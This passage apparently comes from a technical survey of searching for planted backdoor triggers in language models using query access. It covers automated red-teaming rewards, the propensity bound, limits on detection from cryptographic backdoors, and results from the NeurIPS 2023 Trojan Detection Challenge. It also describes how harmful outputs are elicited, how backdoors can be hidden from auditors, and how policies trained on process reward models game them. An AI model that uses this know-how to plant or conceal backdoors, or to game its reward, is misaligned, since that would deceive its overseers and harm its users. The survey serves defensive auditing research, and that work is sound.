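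Yu and Sagae saw a different failure when they trained for longer. Rewards kept rising, but the generator began to reuse a few stock openings, even with the prompt penalty. The messages still varied with the conversation, but became less coherent and diverse. They stopped training early to avoid this, and suggested that longer training might reveal universal triggers that work in any context.

### Rewarding novelty

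A searcher that has found one successful phrase tends to keep producing versions of it, so the search stalls if that phrase is a false trigger. In 2024, Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues addressed this with curiosity-driven red-teaming, which also rewards each prompt for how much it differs, as a whole sentence, from the others. Burzyński and colleagues list this method and work by Alex Beutel and colleagues, which also rewards diversity, among the methods that extended automated red-teaming to attacks that are varied as well as effective.

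Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CALM*, moved the novelty score from sentences to tokens. Their searcher maximises

J = J_A + λ_I J_I − λ_KL J_KL

where J_A is the average harm reward, J_I the novelty bonus, J_KL the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the two λs are weights. The bonus uses a trick for measuring familiarity. A neural network g with fixed random parameters turns each token into an arbitrary list of numbers. A second network, ψ, trains to predict those numbers from the tokens the searcher has used. It predicts well for common tokens and badly for rare ones, so its error measures novelty. *CALM* multiplies two such errors:

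bonus = ‖ψ₁(h) − g₁(h)‖ × ‖ψ₂(h) − g₂(h)‖

Here h is the searcher's own numerical representation of the token. ψ₁ keeps training throughout the search, so its error is large for tokens that have been rare over the whole run. The program resets ψ₂ after every batch, so ψ₂'s error reflects only the searcher's recent output. The bonus doesn't depend on the target, and the harm reward uses only the target's text, so the method works with strict black-box access.

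Zheng and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as the searcher and trained only its last two layers. The targets ranged from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B. In one task, the searcher had to get a target to name a US senator from a list, and the reward was a text match. Both *CALM* and plain reinforcement learning learned to do this, but *CALM* varied less between runs. In a harder task, the searcher had to get the target to write something toxic about a senator, using a prompt that was not toxic. This restriction on the prompt is an all-or-nothing version of the penalty used by Yu and Sagae. *CALM* reached 50% success against Llama-3-8B after about 10,000 queries and over 80% after about 15,000. It beat both plain reinforcement learning and the curiosity-driven method by more than 35% on GPT-2 and more than 50% on Llama 3. Adding the sentence-level diversity score made plain PPO worse, but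 that result comes from one task and a competitor's adaptation of the method, so it doesn't show that sentence-level novelty is generally harmful.

The test for a non-toxic prompt was also weak. Zheng and colleagues checked both prompt and reply against a list of banned words, but several of the successful prompts they print contain no banned word and still begin an accusation or mention a conviction. The target just finishes the sentence, so a human reader would say the prompt provoked the failure.

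A novelty bonus differs between candidates even when they all fail, so a GRPO group of failures still produces an update, though nothing directs it towards the trigger. Once a fragment of the trigger begins to work, the searcher should try small variations on it, but the bonus can discourage this because such variations add little novelty. An auditor could reduce the bonus weight λ_I after the first reliable success, or run a separate search from each promising candidate without any bonus.

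### The propensity bound

In 2025, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, took a different approach to rare behaviours. Its propensity bound, or PRBO, estimates how readily a prompt leads to a behaviour without waiting for the target to show it. A second model, the proposal model, writes replies that show the behaviour, and the program calculates how likely the target is to write them.

Write P(y | x) for the target's probability of giving reply y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) for the proposal model's. The quantity of interest is the target's average score,

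s(x) = Σ P(y | x) S(x, y)

summed over all possible replies. If the judge gives only 0 or 1, s(x) is the probability of the behaviour. A lower bound on it follows in three steps.

1. **Change who writes the replies.** Multiply and divide each term by Q(y | x). The sum becomes Σ Q(y | x) · [P(y | x) S(x, y) / Q(y | x)], which is an average over replies from the proposal model. This step assumes that the proposal model can produce every reply that counts towards s(x).
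2. **Take logarithms.** This gives log s(x) = log E_Q[ P(y | x) S(x, y) / Q(y | x) ], where E_Q means the average over the proposal model's replies.
3. **Apply Jensen's inequality.** The logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. For example, the average of 1 and 100 is 50.5, whose logarithm to base 10 is 1.70, while the logarithms of 1 and 100 are 0 and 2, which average 1.

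The result is

log s(x) ≥ E_Q[ log S(x, y) + log P(y | x) − log Q(y | x) ]

and the right-hand side becomes the reward. The first term favours replies that show the behaviour strongly. The other two correct for having used the wrong model to write them. If the proposal model produces a reply easily and the target almost never would, the correction is large and negative. A score of zero would make the first logarithm infinitely negative, so in practice the proposal model has to show the behaviour nearly every time or the program has to set a minimum score.

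Prompts A and B from earlier show the effect. Suppose the payload has two wordings. A gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 in a million, and B makes each a hundred times more likely. The proposal model always writes the payload and uses each wording half the time. The bound is then −13.84 for A and −9.23 for B, while the true log-probabilities are −13.82 and −9.21. If the search sampled four replies per prompt from the target instead, B would produce at least one success only about 0.04% of the time. With the bound, a few replies from the proposal model are enough to rank B above A. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* likewise describes the purpose as providing a smoother reward for behaviours so rare that the ordinary signal is sparse.

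The bound's accuracy depends on the proposal model. The bound is exact when the proposal model produces the same replies, in the same proportions, as the target does when it shows the behaviour. If half the proposal model's replies used a wording that the target produces with a probability of one in a million, and half used one with a probability of one in a trillion, the bound would correspond to a success rate of two in a billion, which is 500 times too low. A poor proposal model can also lead to prompts being ranked wrongly, since the size of the error may differ from prompt to prompt.

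*Atoxia*'s reward is a special case of this bound. If the proposal model always writes the same fully successful answer y*, then log S and log Q are both zero and the bound reduces to log P(y* | x). The general form lets the auditor describe the behaviour with a rubric instead of specifying an exact answer.

Computing the bound requires the target's token probabilities for text that another model wrote, so an interface that shows probabilities only for the target's own replies is not enough. Some proposal models require further access. Burzyński and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the target until it rarely refused, which requires the weights. In its later study of jailbreaks, Transluce instead wrote the start of the target's reasoning and let the target continue.

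According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page where the mathematics channel presents research organisations, Transluce used the bound to train searchers against Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The searchers wrote realistic prompts and found previously unknown behaviours, including encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming messages.

Burzyński and colleagues found more mixed results when they compared the bound with the judge's score as a reward. They trained each searcher on eight prohibited tasks at once and tested it on 39 others. Against Gemma 4 31B, the searcher trained on the bound succeeded on 60.0% of attempts, compared with 7.0% for the one trained directly on the judge's score. Against gpt-oss-120b, the gap was much smaller, at 62.8% and 56.4%. But when they trained a separate searcher for each task in a harder set, the searchers trained on the bound clearly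 succeeded on only one of the twelve combinations of task and target.

Many of these failures began because the searcher, a safety-trained model, kept refusing to write the prompts. Removing its refusals on one task helped one run out of three, and quadrupling the number of candidates per step helped none. These failures are discouraging because an auditor looking for one payload in one model is closer to the single-task setting. The searcher's refusals would matter less, though, for a payload as harmless as a change of language.

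On the single tasks, Burzyński and colleagues did better by keeping the judge's score as the reward and changing the target model. They trained an add-on that suppressed refusals, applied it at full strength, and weakened it in steps until the searcher faced the original model. This method had a higher average success rate than the bound on all twelve combinations, though several averages were 1% or less. It requires access to the model's weights. Like the sequence of increasingly resistant models that Yin and colleagues used, it suits elicitation better than recovery.

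### Comparing with a reference model

All the rewards so far measure whether an input works, and most would give a strong jailbreak as much credit as a planted trigger. An auditor who has a reference model can put it into the reward:

R(c) = (success rate on the suspect model) − (success rate on the reference model)

Suppose candidates A and B each succeed on 90% of prompts with the suspect model. With the reference model, A succeeds on 80% and B on 5%.

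| Candidate | Suspect | Reference | Difference | Advantage from success alone | Advantage from the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0 | +1 |

In a GRPO group of these two candidates, the plain success rate is the same for both, so the searcher learns nothing. Rewarding the difference in success rate between the two models gives only B a positive advantage, and the searcher moves away from the weakness that both models share. This requires only text access to both models, though each candidate needs twice as many queries. The reward can still be sparse, because the difference is zero whenever both models have a success rate of zero.

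Developers can sometimes use an earlier version of the same model as the reference. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a method that compares a model's raw token scores before and after post-training to find rare behaviours the training introduced. The method needs access to those scores, but a contrast reward could compare the same two models using only the text they produce.

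A trustworthy reference model may not exist, however. A customer who pays per query usually has no access to an earlier version, and that version may also contain the backdoor. Gaperon's triggers were in the pretraining text, so the Latin phrase might work equally well on a Gaperon model and a further fine-tuned copy, and the search would not be rewarded for finding it. Models from different developers are less likely to share a planted trigger, but they differ in many other ways. If the reference model has better safety training, an ordinary jailbreak could work on 90% of prompts on the suspect and 5% on the reference, the same rates as candidate B.

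Subtracting the highest success rate among several reference models would filter out more of the shared weaknesses, but not accidental weaknesses that only the suspect has. A large difference therefore shows that the behaviour is specific to the suspect among the models compared, and the auditor needs other evidence that someone put it there.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge's mistakes do more damage in a search than in an ordinary evaluation, because the searcher is trained to produce whatever scores well. These mistakes matter most when the payload is rare. Suppose the target shows the payload in one reply in a thousand, and the judge recognises 90% of payloads but also wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies. About 2.1% of replies will earn a reward, and 96% of those rewards will be mistakes. The first updates will mostly train the searcher to elicit harmless replies that the judge wrongly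 flags.

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, in mathematics, where the right answer is easy to check. Models trained by reinforcement learning on those scores earned rewards above 0.9 out of 1 while almost none of their answers were correct. The study traced 43% of the gain in reward to changes in style.

Judges of harmful behaviour have similar gaps. In *WeirdChat*, a catalogue of over 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour in six open models, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) found that automated search often exploited gaps in their rubrics. For example, their first judge for self-harm flagged advice to put ice on the skin. They repaired each rubric by running the search against a draft, having a person label the transcripts it found, and using a language model to revise the rubric wherever the judge and the person disagreed.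 They repeated this until the labels consistently matched. Because the transcripts came from the search, the human labelling focused on mistakes that a search would find.

A simpler judge is easier to inspect but not necessarily more accurate. Zheng and colleagues chose a word list for *CALM* because subtle changes in wording can fool a neural classifier. But a word list flags banned words in harmless sentences and misses threats made in polite language. Du and colleagues scored the same attacks on GPT-4o both by keywords and by asking GPT-4o whether each reply was toxic. For their searcher trained on Llama 3, the success rate was 38.5% by keywords and 13.5% when GPT-4o was the judge.

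Even capable judges with a detailed rubric disagree. When Burzyński and colleagues had five other models rescore a sample of their results, pairs of different judges gave the same pass-or-fail verdict 77.7% to 89.6% of the time. Two runs of the original judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed 92.9% of the time, so some of the disagreement comes from inconsistency between runs. The other judges also tended to score gpt-oss-120b's replies lower than it did. Judges can also agree on a wrong verdict, and the researchers think they would probably need human experts to be confident in their verdicts.

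A contrast reward cancels a judge's error only if both models produce the misjudged reply equally often. If the suspect model tends to use a phrasing that the judge mistakes for the payload, and the reference model doesn't, the search may settle on prompts that elicit that phrasing. Before treating a candidate as a trigger, an auditor should score it on new prompts with a judge not used in training, and read a sample of the replies.

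## What theory says a search by queries can and cannot establish

A search can improve its guesses only if some incomplete or inexact version of the trigger changes the score. Otherwise it can only try strings until one works, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 3.3 × 10¹³ possible three-token strings. The table gives the largest number of trials a search could need and how long they would take at 1,000 queries a second.

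| What raises the reward | Most trials needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Only the complete trigger | 3.3 × 10¹³ | About 1,000 years |
| The first two tokens together, then the third | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 12 days |
| Each correct token by itself | 96,000 | 96 seconds |

In the last case, the searcher tries all 32,000 tokens in the first position with arbitrary tokens in the other two, keeps the best token, then does the same for the next position. In the first case, each failure rules out only one string. If all strings are equally likely to be the trigger, a year of testing has about one chance in a thousand of finding it, however the searcher chooses what to try.

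Real backdoors usually fall between these extremes. The figure of 96,000 queries applies only if a single trial is enough to recognise a correct token. If a correct token raised the success rate from 0 to only 5%, the searcher would need 59 queries per token to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The whole search would then take up to 5.7 million queries, or about an hour and a half, which is still practical. The figure of 1,000 years applies if the attacker chose the tokens at random, but people rarely do this. Three words from a list of 3,000 common ones make only 2.7 × 10¹⁰ combinations, which would take about ten months to try.

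### What silence proves

Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 independently sampled prompts and never sees the payload. If the true failure rate were r, the probability of this result would be (1 − r)^10,000, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.0003. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.0003. In general, n queries without a payload give a bound of about 3/n, so a bound of one in a million requires about 3 million queries. If the judge recognises only 90% of payloads, the bound from 10,000 queries rises to about 0.00033.

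A true rate just below 0.0003 would still mean almost 300 failures in a million uses. More importantly, the bound applies only to the distribution the auditor sampled from. Gaperon's Latin phrase almost never occurs in ordinary English prompts, so a Gaperon model could pass this test even if the phrase triggered its backdoor 99% of the time.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) states the same problem in terms of the trigger rate ε, the share of sampled inputs that contain the trigger. It gives mε as the upper limit on the probability of detecting the trigger with m queries, even if the evaluator adapts each query to earlier results. With 10,000 queries and a trigger rate of one in a million, that limit is 1%. For adaptive queries, the limit can hold only if failed queries give no information about where the trigger lies. For example, a random three-token string has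 a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of being the trigger, but if each correct token raises the reward by itself, an adaptive search finds the trigger within 96,000 trials.

The 3/n bound doesn't apply to the candidates a searcher tries while it is learning, because each batch depends on the previous ones and the distribution keeps changing. After 10,000 failures, the auditor knows little more than that those candidates did not work when tried. To get a valid bound, the auditor can stop the training and draw 10,000 new candidates from the frozen searcher. That bound applies only to candidates from this searcher, which may be nothing like the trigger.

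### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Some researchers try to estimate failure rates that are too small to measure by sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when the rate is far below 1/n, the estimate from n samples is almost always zero, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. One remedy is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the failure more common and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of input x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability under the new distribution, then

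failure rate = E_q[ (p(x) / q(x)) × 1(x produces the payload) ]

where E_q is the average over inputs drawn from q, and the last factor is 1 if the payload appears and 0 otherwise. For example, a phrase might occur in one ordinary prompt in a billion, while a trained searcher writes it one time in a hundred. Each success then has a weight of 10⁻⁹ / 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷. Successes make up 1% of the samples, so the average is 10⁻⁹, which is correct.

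Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can become an estimator in this way, provided someone can calculate the ratio p/q. An auditor who owns the searcher can calculate q, and could get p from a second language model that stands in for ordinary users. But if the searcher never finds the trigger, the estimate is zero.

Wu and Hilton tested the idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare outputs were single tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured with over 4 billion samples. Each estimation method could make only 65,536 calls to the model. The two importance-sampling methods gave the best estimates. The one that scored each input position separately did better on the smaller models. The one that took account of combinations of tokens did better on the larger models, probably because larger models depend more on how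 tokens interact. If that trend continues, large models will be further from the easy case in which each correct token raises the reward by itself. However, these models were tiny and had no planted triggers, and both methods used gradients, which a black-box auditor doesn't have.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that even these searches often find no input that produces the rarest outputs. Its method instead searches the model's internal activations and breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. It sets rising thresholds for a score, estimates the probability of passing each one given that the previous one was passed, and multiplies these probabilities. Nine steps with a probability of 10% each give 10⁻⁹. The method needs a score that rises before the failure occurs, just as a trigger search needs near misses.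 It yields activations instead of prompts, so an auditor could learn that a failure is possible without learning which input causes it.

Wu and Hilton give a more extreme example of this difference. The hash function SHA-256 turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is computationally infeasible, but estimating the probability of that output is easy, because all outputs are about equally likely. Estimating how often a payload would occur and finding its trigger are therefore separate problems, and either can be much harder than the other.

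Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from prompts that have mostly failed. They first estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the probability that a reply to it shows the behaviour. They convert this to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

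Extending the line predicts how likely the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set is to elicit the behaviour. The tests on misuse used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

These forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and that the highest scores follow a smooth curve. The second assumption is plausible for ordinary weaknesses, which many prompts exploit to different degrees, but a narrow backdoor breaks it. If the backdoor's trigger appears in one prompt in 10 million, a test set of 1,000 prompts has a 0.01% chance of containing it. If prompts that nearly match the trigger have no effect, the ten highest scores will almost always come from unrelated prompts, and the forecast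 will be the same as for a clean model.

Jones and colleagues also warn that optimising prompts to find a behaviour can turn up failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others because the search looked at the wrong kind of input or got stuck. A failure's rarity in ordinary use is less reassuring to a backdoor auditor, because an attacker who knows the trigger can use it at will.

### Many inputs, one output

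Even an auditor who found every input that produced the payload might not be able to tell which one was the planted trigger. Two models could respond identically to every possible input, with phrases A and B both setting off the payload, although someone planted A in the first model and B in the second. In each model, the other phrase works by accident. No number of queries can show which phrase was planted in which model. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that different explanations predict exactly the same data.

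Accidental triggers can also far outnumber the planted one. If only one three-token string in a billion worked by accident, there would be about 33,000 accidental triggers. A search that was equally likely to land on any trigger would find the planted one about once in 33,000 successes. Near misses can improve these odds if the planted trigger has more of them than the accidental triggers do, or worsen them if it has fewer.

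To identify the planted trigger, the auditor therefore needs information beyond the suspect model's replies, or an assumption about how planted triggers differ from accidental ones. Bhasin and colleagues assume that planted triggers keep working after small changes, such as different capitalisation or added punctuation, while other strings do not. They are less consistent about larger changes, first suggesting that a planted trigger will survive an appended instruction that ought to make no difference, but later counting a candidate as planted in their verification procedure if such an instruction greatly changes the reply. These assumptions are reasonable guesses about how training works, but they do not follow from the definition of a backdoor.

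A reference model provides outside information, but it can't rule out accidental weaknesses that only the suspect model has, and planting a trigger can itself create such weaknesses. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the poisoned models it tested also became easier to jailbreak with unrelated strings. The paper concludes that a high success rate is evidence that the behaviour can be elicited, but doesn't prove that someone planted a trigger.

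In a post about the same work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues add that ordinary models have many harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors. For example, if a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish. The phrase satisfies both inequalities that define a backdoor, since answers in Spanish are common with it and rare without it. An auditor who searched for any phrase that sharply changed a model's behaviour would find an enormous number of harmless ones.

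They conclude that a defender must know which behaviour to look for, partly because a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears. This argument is strong for a search by queries, which needs something to reward. It is weaker for an auditor who has the model's files and may find traces left when the backdoor was planted.

However, naming the behaviour may not be enough. An auditor who suspected that Gaperon switches language and rewarded every French reply would mostly find prompts that ask for French. The reward has to describe both the behaviour and the circumstances that make it improper, such as answering in French when nothing in the prompt asks for it. An auditor who doesn't know the payload could list the serious possibilities and search for each one separately, but finding none of them would give no evidence about payloads not on the list.

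### Backdoors that cryptography can hide

The number of possible inputs and the ambiguity of the outputs limit a search by queries, and an attacker can also use cryptography to make a trigger infeasible to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that, for any procedure that trains a classifier, an attacker can add a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect by queries. An auditor is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

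The trigger in the proof works like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model can therefore detect a trigger without containing the information needed to make one, and an auditor who found a trigger would in effect have forged a signature.

This result holds even if the auditor has a perfect reference model. An auditor who can query both the original classifier and the backdoored one cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ, so a reward based on the difference between the two models would be zero on every query. Reading the backdoored model's weights doesn't help the auditor find a trigger either, although it may reveal that the model checks signatures. Seeing triggers that the attacker has already used doesn't help the auditor make new ones.

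Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result for two simple kinds of network that use random features. No efficient test can detect a backdoor in these networks, even one that uses the weights and the training data, assuming that certain other mathematical problems are hard. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. But this backdoor is easier to copy, since anyone who sees one altered input can learn to alter others. The researchers call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

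These theorems concern classifiers, but in 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues applied the idea to transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) explains that they built cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. They claim that a defender cannot elicit the payload even with full access to those weights. If they are right, no practical search would find the trigger, whatever reward the search used.

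### Recognising a trigger is easier than finding it

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who already has a suspicious input and must decide whether it is a trigger. They define the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function from some class of functions, each of which answers 0 or 1.
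2. Chance selects a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but may differ from the normal function on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the normal function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which.

The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it freely could make the two cases indistinguishable. With unlimited computing time, the defender can win with near certainty exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension, a measure of the class's flexibility, is the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way.

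The defender learns an approximation of the function from random examples and uses it to predict the function's output on the suspicious input. They repeat this with new examples and take a majority vote of the predictions. A narrow backdoor rarely affects the random examples, so the approximations tend to behave like the normal function. If the vote differs from the function's actual output, the input is probably a trigger.

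As ε shrinks, a search by random queries therefore takes longer, but a defender who has the trigger becomes more likely to recognise it. A company that records its users' prompts might recognise a trigger among them even if a search for triggers had failed. However, the guarantee is of little direct use for language models because they are so flexible. If d were a billion, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that changed far fewer than one answer in a billion.

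Computing time imposes another limit. Christiano and colleagues show that if a class of functions is efficiently learnable, the defender can also win efficiently. But for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing whether a given input is the trigger, even with a full description of the function. This result assumes that one-way functions exist, and that a form of obfuscation exists that hides how a program works.

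### Backdoors made by ordinary fine-tuning

An attacker has to control a model's weights to build a cryptographic check into it. Most experimental backdoors come instead from poisoned training examples, which pair triggers with the payload and other inputs with normal replies. Kaneko proves that this method can't give the attacker the same protection, because any rule for recognising triggers that such training can install can also be learned from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and get an equally accurate copy of the rule.

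Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and a secret key determined which lists were triggers. In the easy version, the key was one position in the list, and an input was a trigger if the number there was large enough. With 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies did so with 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the key combined all 16 numbers in a way that resembles a cryptographic problem, and both the backdoored models and the copies scored about 50%, which is chance. The backdoored models scored 82% to 87% on their training examples, which they had partly memorised without learning the rule.

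The theorem applies only when information about the trigger rule reaches the model solely through the labels on the training examples, and those examples come from the same distribution on which the attacker wants the backdoor to work. It does not cover backdoors made by editing weights, such as Microsoft's edit to fewer than ten neurons, or poisoned examples that an attacker has optimised using a secret key.

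For an auditor, the most important condition is that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, which are what the auditor is searching for. If the trigger is a random three-token string, a model can learn it easily from examples, and so can a defender who has them. But if only the complete string works, an auditor without examples would still need 1,000 years of queries. An attacker can therefore defeat a search by queries with a random string and no cryptography, provided that training teaches the model to ignore partial matches.

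Kaneko also measured how many examples a defender needs for backdoors that fire only when a prompt contains every string in a set. A method that uses the model's gradients proposed likely triggers, and the model's replies served as labels. For sets of one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight strings, it needed about three times as many, and for ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples. The defender's training method was the same throughout, so the increase came from the difficulty of obtaining good examples. An auditor limited to queries would have to obtain them without gradients.

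## Experiments in which a learned search had to recover a planted trigger

Researchers can measure recovery only on a model whose triggers they know. The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, supplied such models (a "trojan" is a backdoor). NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* lists two main tracks, one for discovering planted triggers and one for making a safety-trained model misbehave. For the trigger track, the organisers fine-tuned two sizes of Pythia, an open model family, so that certain innocent-looking sentences made them produce malicious outputs. In one example, a remark about investing money made the model write a malicious system command.

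In the competition described in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), each model had 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 payloads. Entrants received the full list of payloads, the triggers for 20 of them, and the model's weights from before and after the planting. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 payloads. An auditor of a real model would seldom have any of this information, so failure under these conditions is stronger evidence that triggers are hard to find than failure when one can only query the model.

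### Eliciting the payload without finding the trigger

The contest scored elicitation and recovery separately. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, explain that both scores use BLEU, a measure of overlap between two texts that researchers originally developed for machine translation:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the candidate's single words that also occur in the reference text, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. BP is a penalty for a candidate that is shorter than the reference. The two scores are:

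- **REASR** (reverse-engineered attack success rate) = the average of BLEU(model's output, payload). It measures elicitation.
- **Recall** = the average, over all planted triggers, of BLEU(closest submitted candidate, planted trigger). It measures recovery.

The best run on the smaller model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, had a REASR of 0.987 and a recall of 0.167. Guessing would have given a similar recall. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) reports that random sentences resembling the known triggers have a recall of 0.14 because they share some words with the real ones by chance. The earlier contest paper gives a range of 14% to 17% for the same baseline, which includes the winning score. Straznickas and colleagues, who won on that model, say that nobody found the planted triggers. The organisers ranked entries by the average of the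 two scores, so a team that elicited every payload and guessed at the triggers would have scored about 0.57, almost the same as the winners' 0.577.

The winning team used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that needs the model's weights. At each step, GCG uses gradients to list promising replacements for every token in the candidate, tests a random selection of them, and keeps the one that makes the payload most likely. Maloyan and colleagues report that simple black-box evolutionary algorithms, which don't need the weights, could also find inputs that produced the payloads.

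Straznickas and colleagues found out why a search for effective inputs misses planted triggers by starting GCG at known triggers and letting it look for improvements. In the final contest model, GCG kept only about 33% of these triggers unchanged. For the rest, changing a few tokens made the payload more likely. In the organisers' earlier practice model, only 5.5% of the triggers were local optima. A search that rewards only effectiveness will therefore usually move away from the planted trigger even if it starts there. The team tried several changes to the objective to favour planted triggers, but none worked.

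The team also found that the search for one payload's trigger was much faster when it started from a known trigger for an unrelated payload, sometimes needing only one to three steps. The team could not explain this, but it may mean that the planted triggers share some internal mechanism. However, these faster searches found only other inputs that produced the payload, not the planted triggers themselves.

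These results come from a model with an unusually large number of backdoors, all of which produce fixed strings. BLEU also gives little credit to paraphrases, so a method that recovered a trigger's meaning in different words would have scored badly. Because the planted triggers were exact sentences, however, GCG's poor results still count against it. Straznickas and colleagues add that detecting that a model has been tampered with is probably much easier than reconstructing the exact trigger, but the contest did not test detection.

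### A searcher trained on example triggers

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning-Driven LLM Agent for Automated Attacks on LLMs*, tried a learned search on the contest's smaller model. Their method, RLTA (reinforcement learning targeted attack), gives the searcher a payload and uses PPO to train it to write a trigger for that payload. The reward is

R = α · BLEU(candidate, planted trigger) + β · BLEU(output, payload)

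where α and β are weights. The program can compute the β term from the text of the target's reply, but the α term requires the planted trigger, which is what an auditor is trying to find. RLTA therefore had black-box access to the model along with inside knowledge of its backdoors. Wang and colleagues trained the searcher on 80 pairs of triggers and payloads and tested it on 20 others. In the test, the searcher saw a new payload and wrote a trigger in a single attempt, without any feedback from the target.

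When the searcher was a Pythia model the same size as the target, RLTA reached a REASR of 0.94 and a recall of 0.15 on the held-out pairs. That recall is no better than guessing, even though the reward directly favoured outputs that resembled the true triggers. This is probably because the triggers and payloads had no connection in meaning, so eighty examples could teach the searcher what kind of sentence the organisers used as triggers but not which one went with a new payload. Searchers built on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B had a slightly higher recall of 0.20, which might come from learning that style or, with only 20 test pairs, from chance.

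The searcher could have reached its REASR of 0.94, which is impressive for a single attempt, without using the backdoors at all. It is shown the payload, and nothing in the reward stops it from copying parts of the payload into the prompt for the target to repeat. In the contest's other track, Straznickas and colleagues found that it is much easier to make a model output a given text if the prompt contains that text. Wang and colleagues also ran their method on three models with no planted triggers, rewarding only the similarity of the output to a chosen harmful string. A Llama 3 searcher scored between 0.75 and 0.80 on all three, so the method's success on a model is not evidence of a backdoor.

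The published recall figures for GCG in this contest look inconsistent, with 0.167 in one place, 0.109 in another and 0.09 in a third.

| Search | Reported by | REASR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | Maloyan | – | 0.14 |
| GCG, public code | Maloyan and colleagues | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| GCG, winning team | Maloyan and colleagues | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| GCG | Wang and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.09 |
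| RLTA, Pythia-1.4B searcher | Wang and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| RLTA, Llama-3-8B searcher | Wang and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| RLTA, Vicuna-7B searcher | Wang and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| RLTA, Llama-2-7B searcher | Wang and colleagues | 0.32 | 0.20 |

The run with the public code elicited almost nothing, which mainly shows that GCG's default settings suited this model badly. The winning team tuned those settings, cutting the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17. It also changed the objective so that the search concentrated on the least likely token of the payload. These changes explain the gap in REASR.

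The winning run and the run that Wang and colleagues report probably differ in recall because they were scored differently. Each contest entry contained 20 candidates per payload, and the recall formula used the candidate closest to each planted trigger. The winners also filled their starting pools with known triggers and dropped candidates that were too similar to each other. Both steps make accidental matches more likely. Wang and colleagues' formula compares one candidate with one planted trigger. They also describe the model as containing 100 pairs, while the contest paper counts 1,000 triggers, so they may have used only one trigger per payload. Maloyan cautions that both scores depend on the contest's protocol. These differences don't affect the main result, because every recall figure in the table is near or below the level of guessing.

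### Training the poisoned model to name its own trigger

Shen and colleagues had much more success by using the poisoned model itself to search for the trigger. They considered a company that fine-tunes a model on data from its users, some of whom may be malicious.

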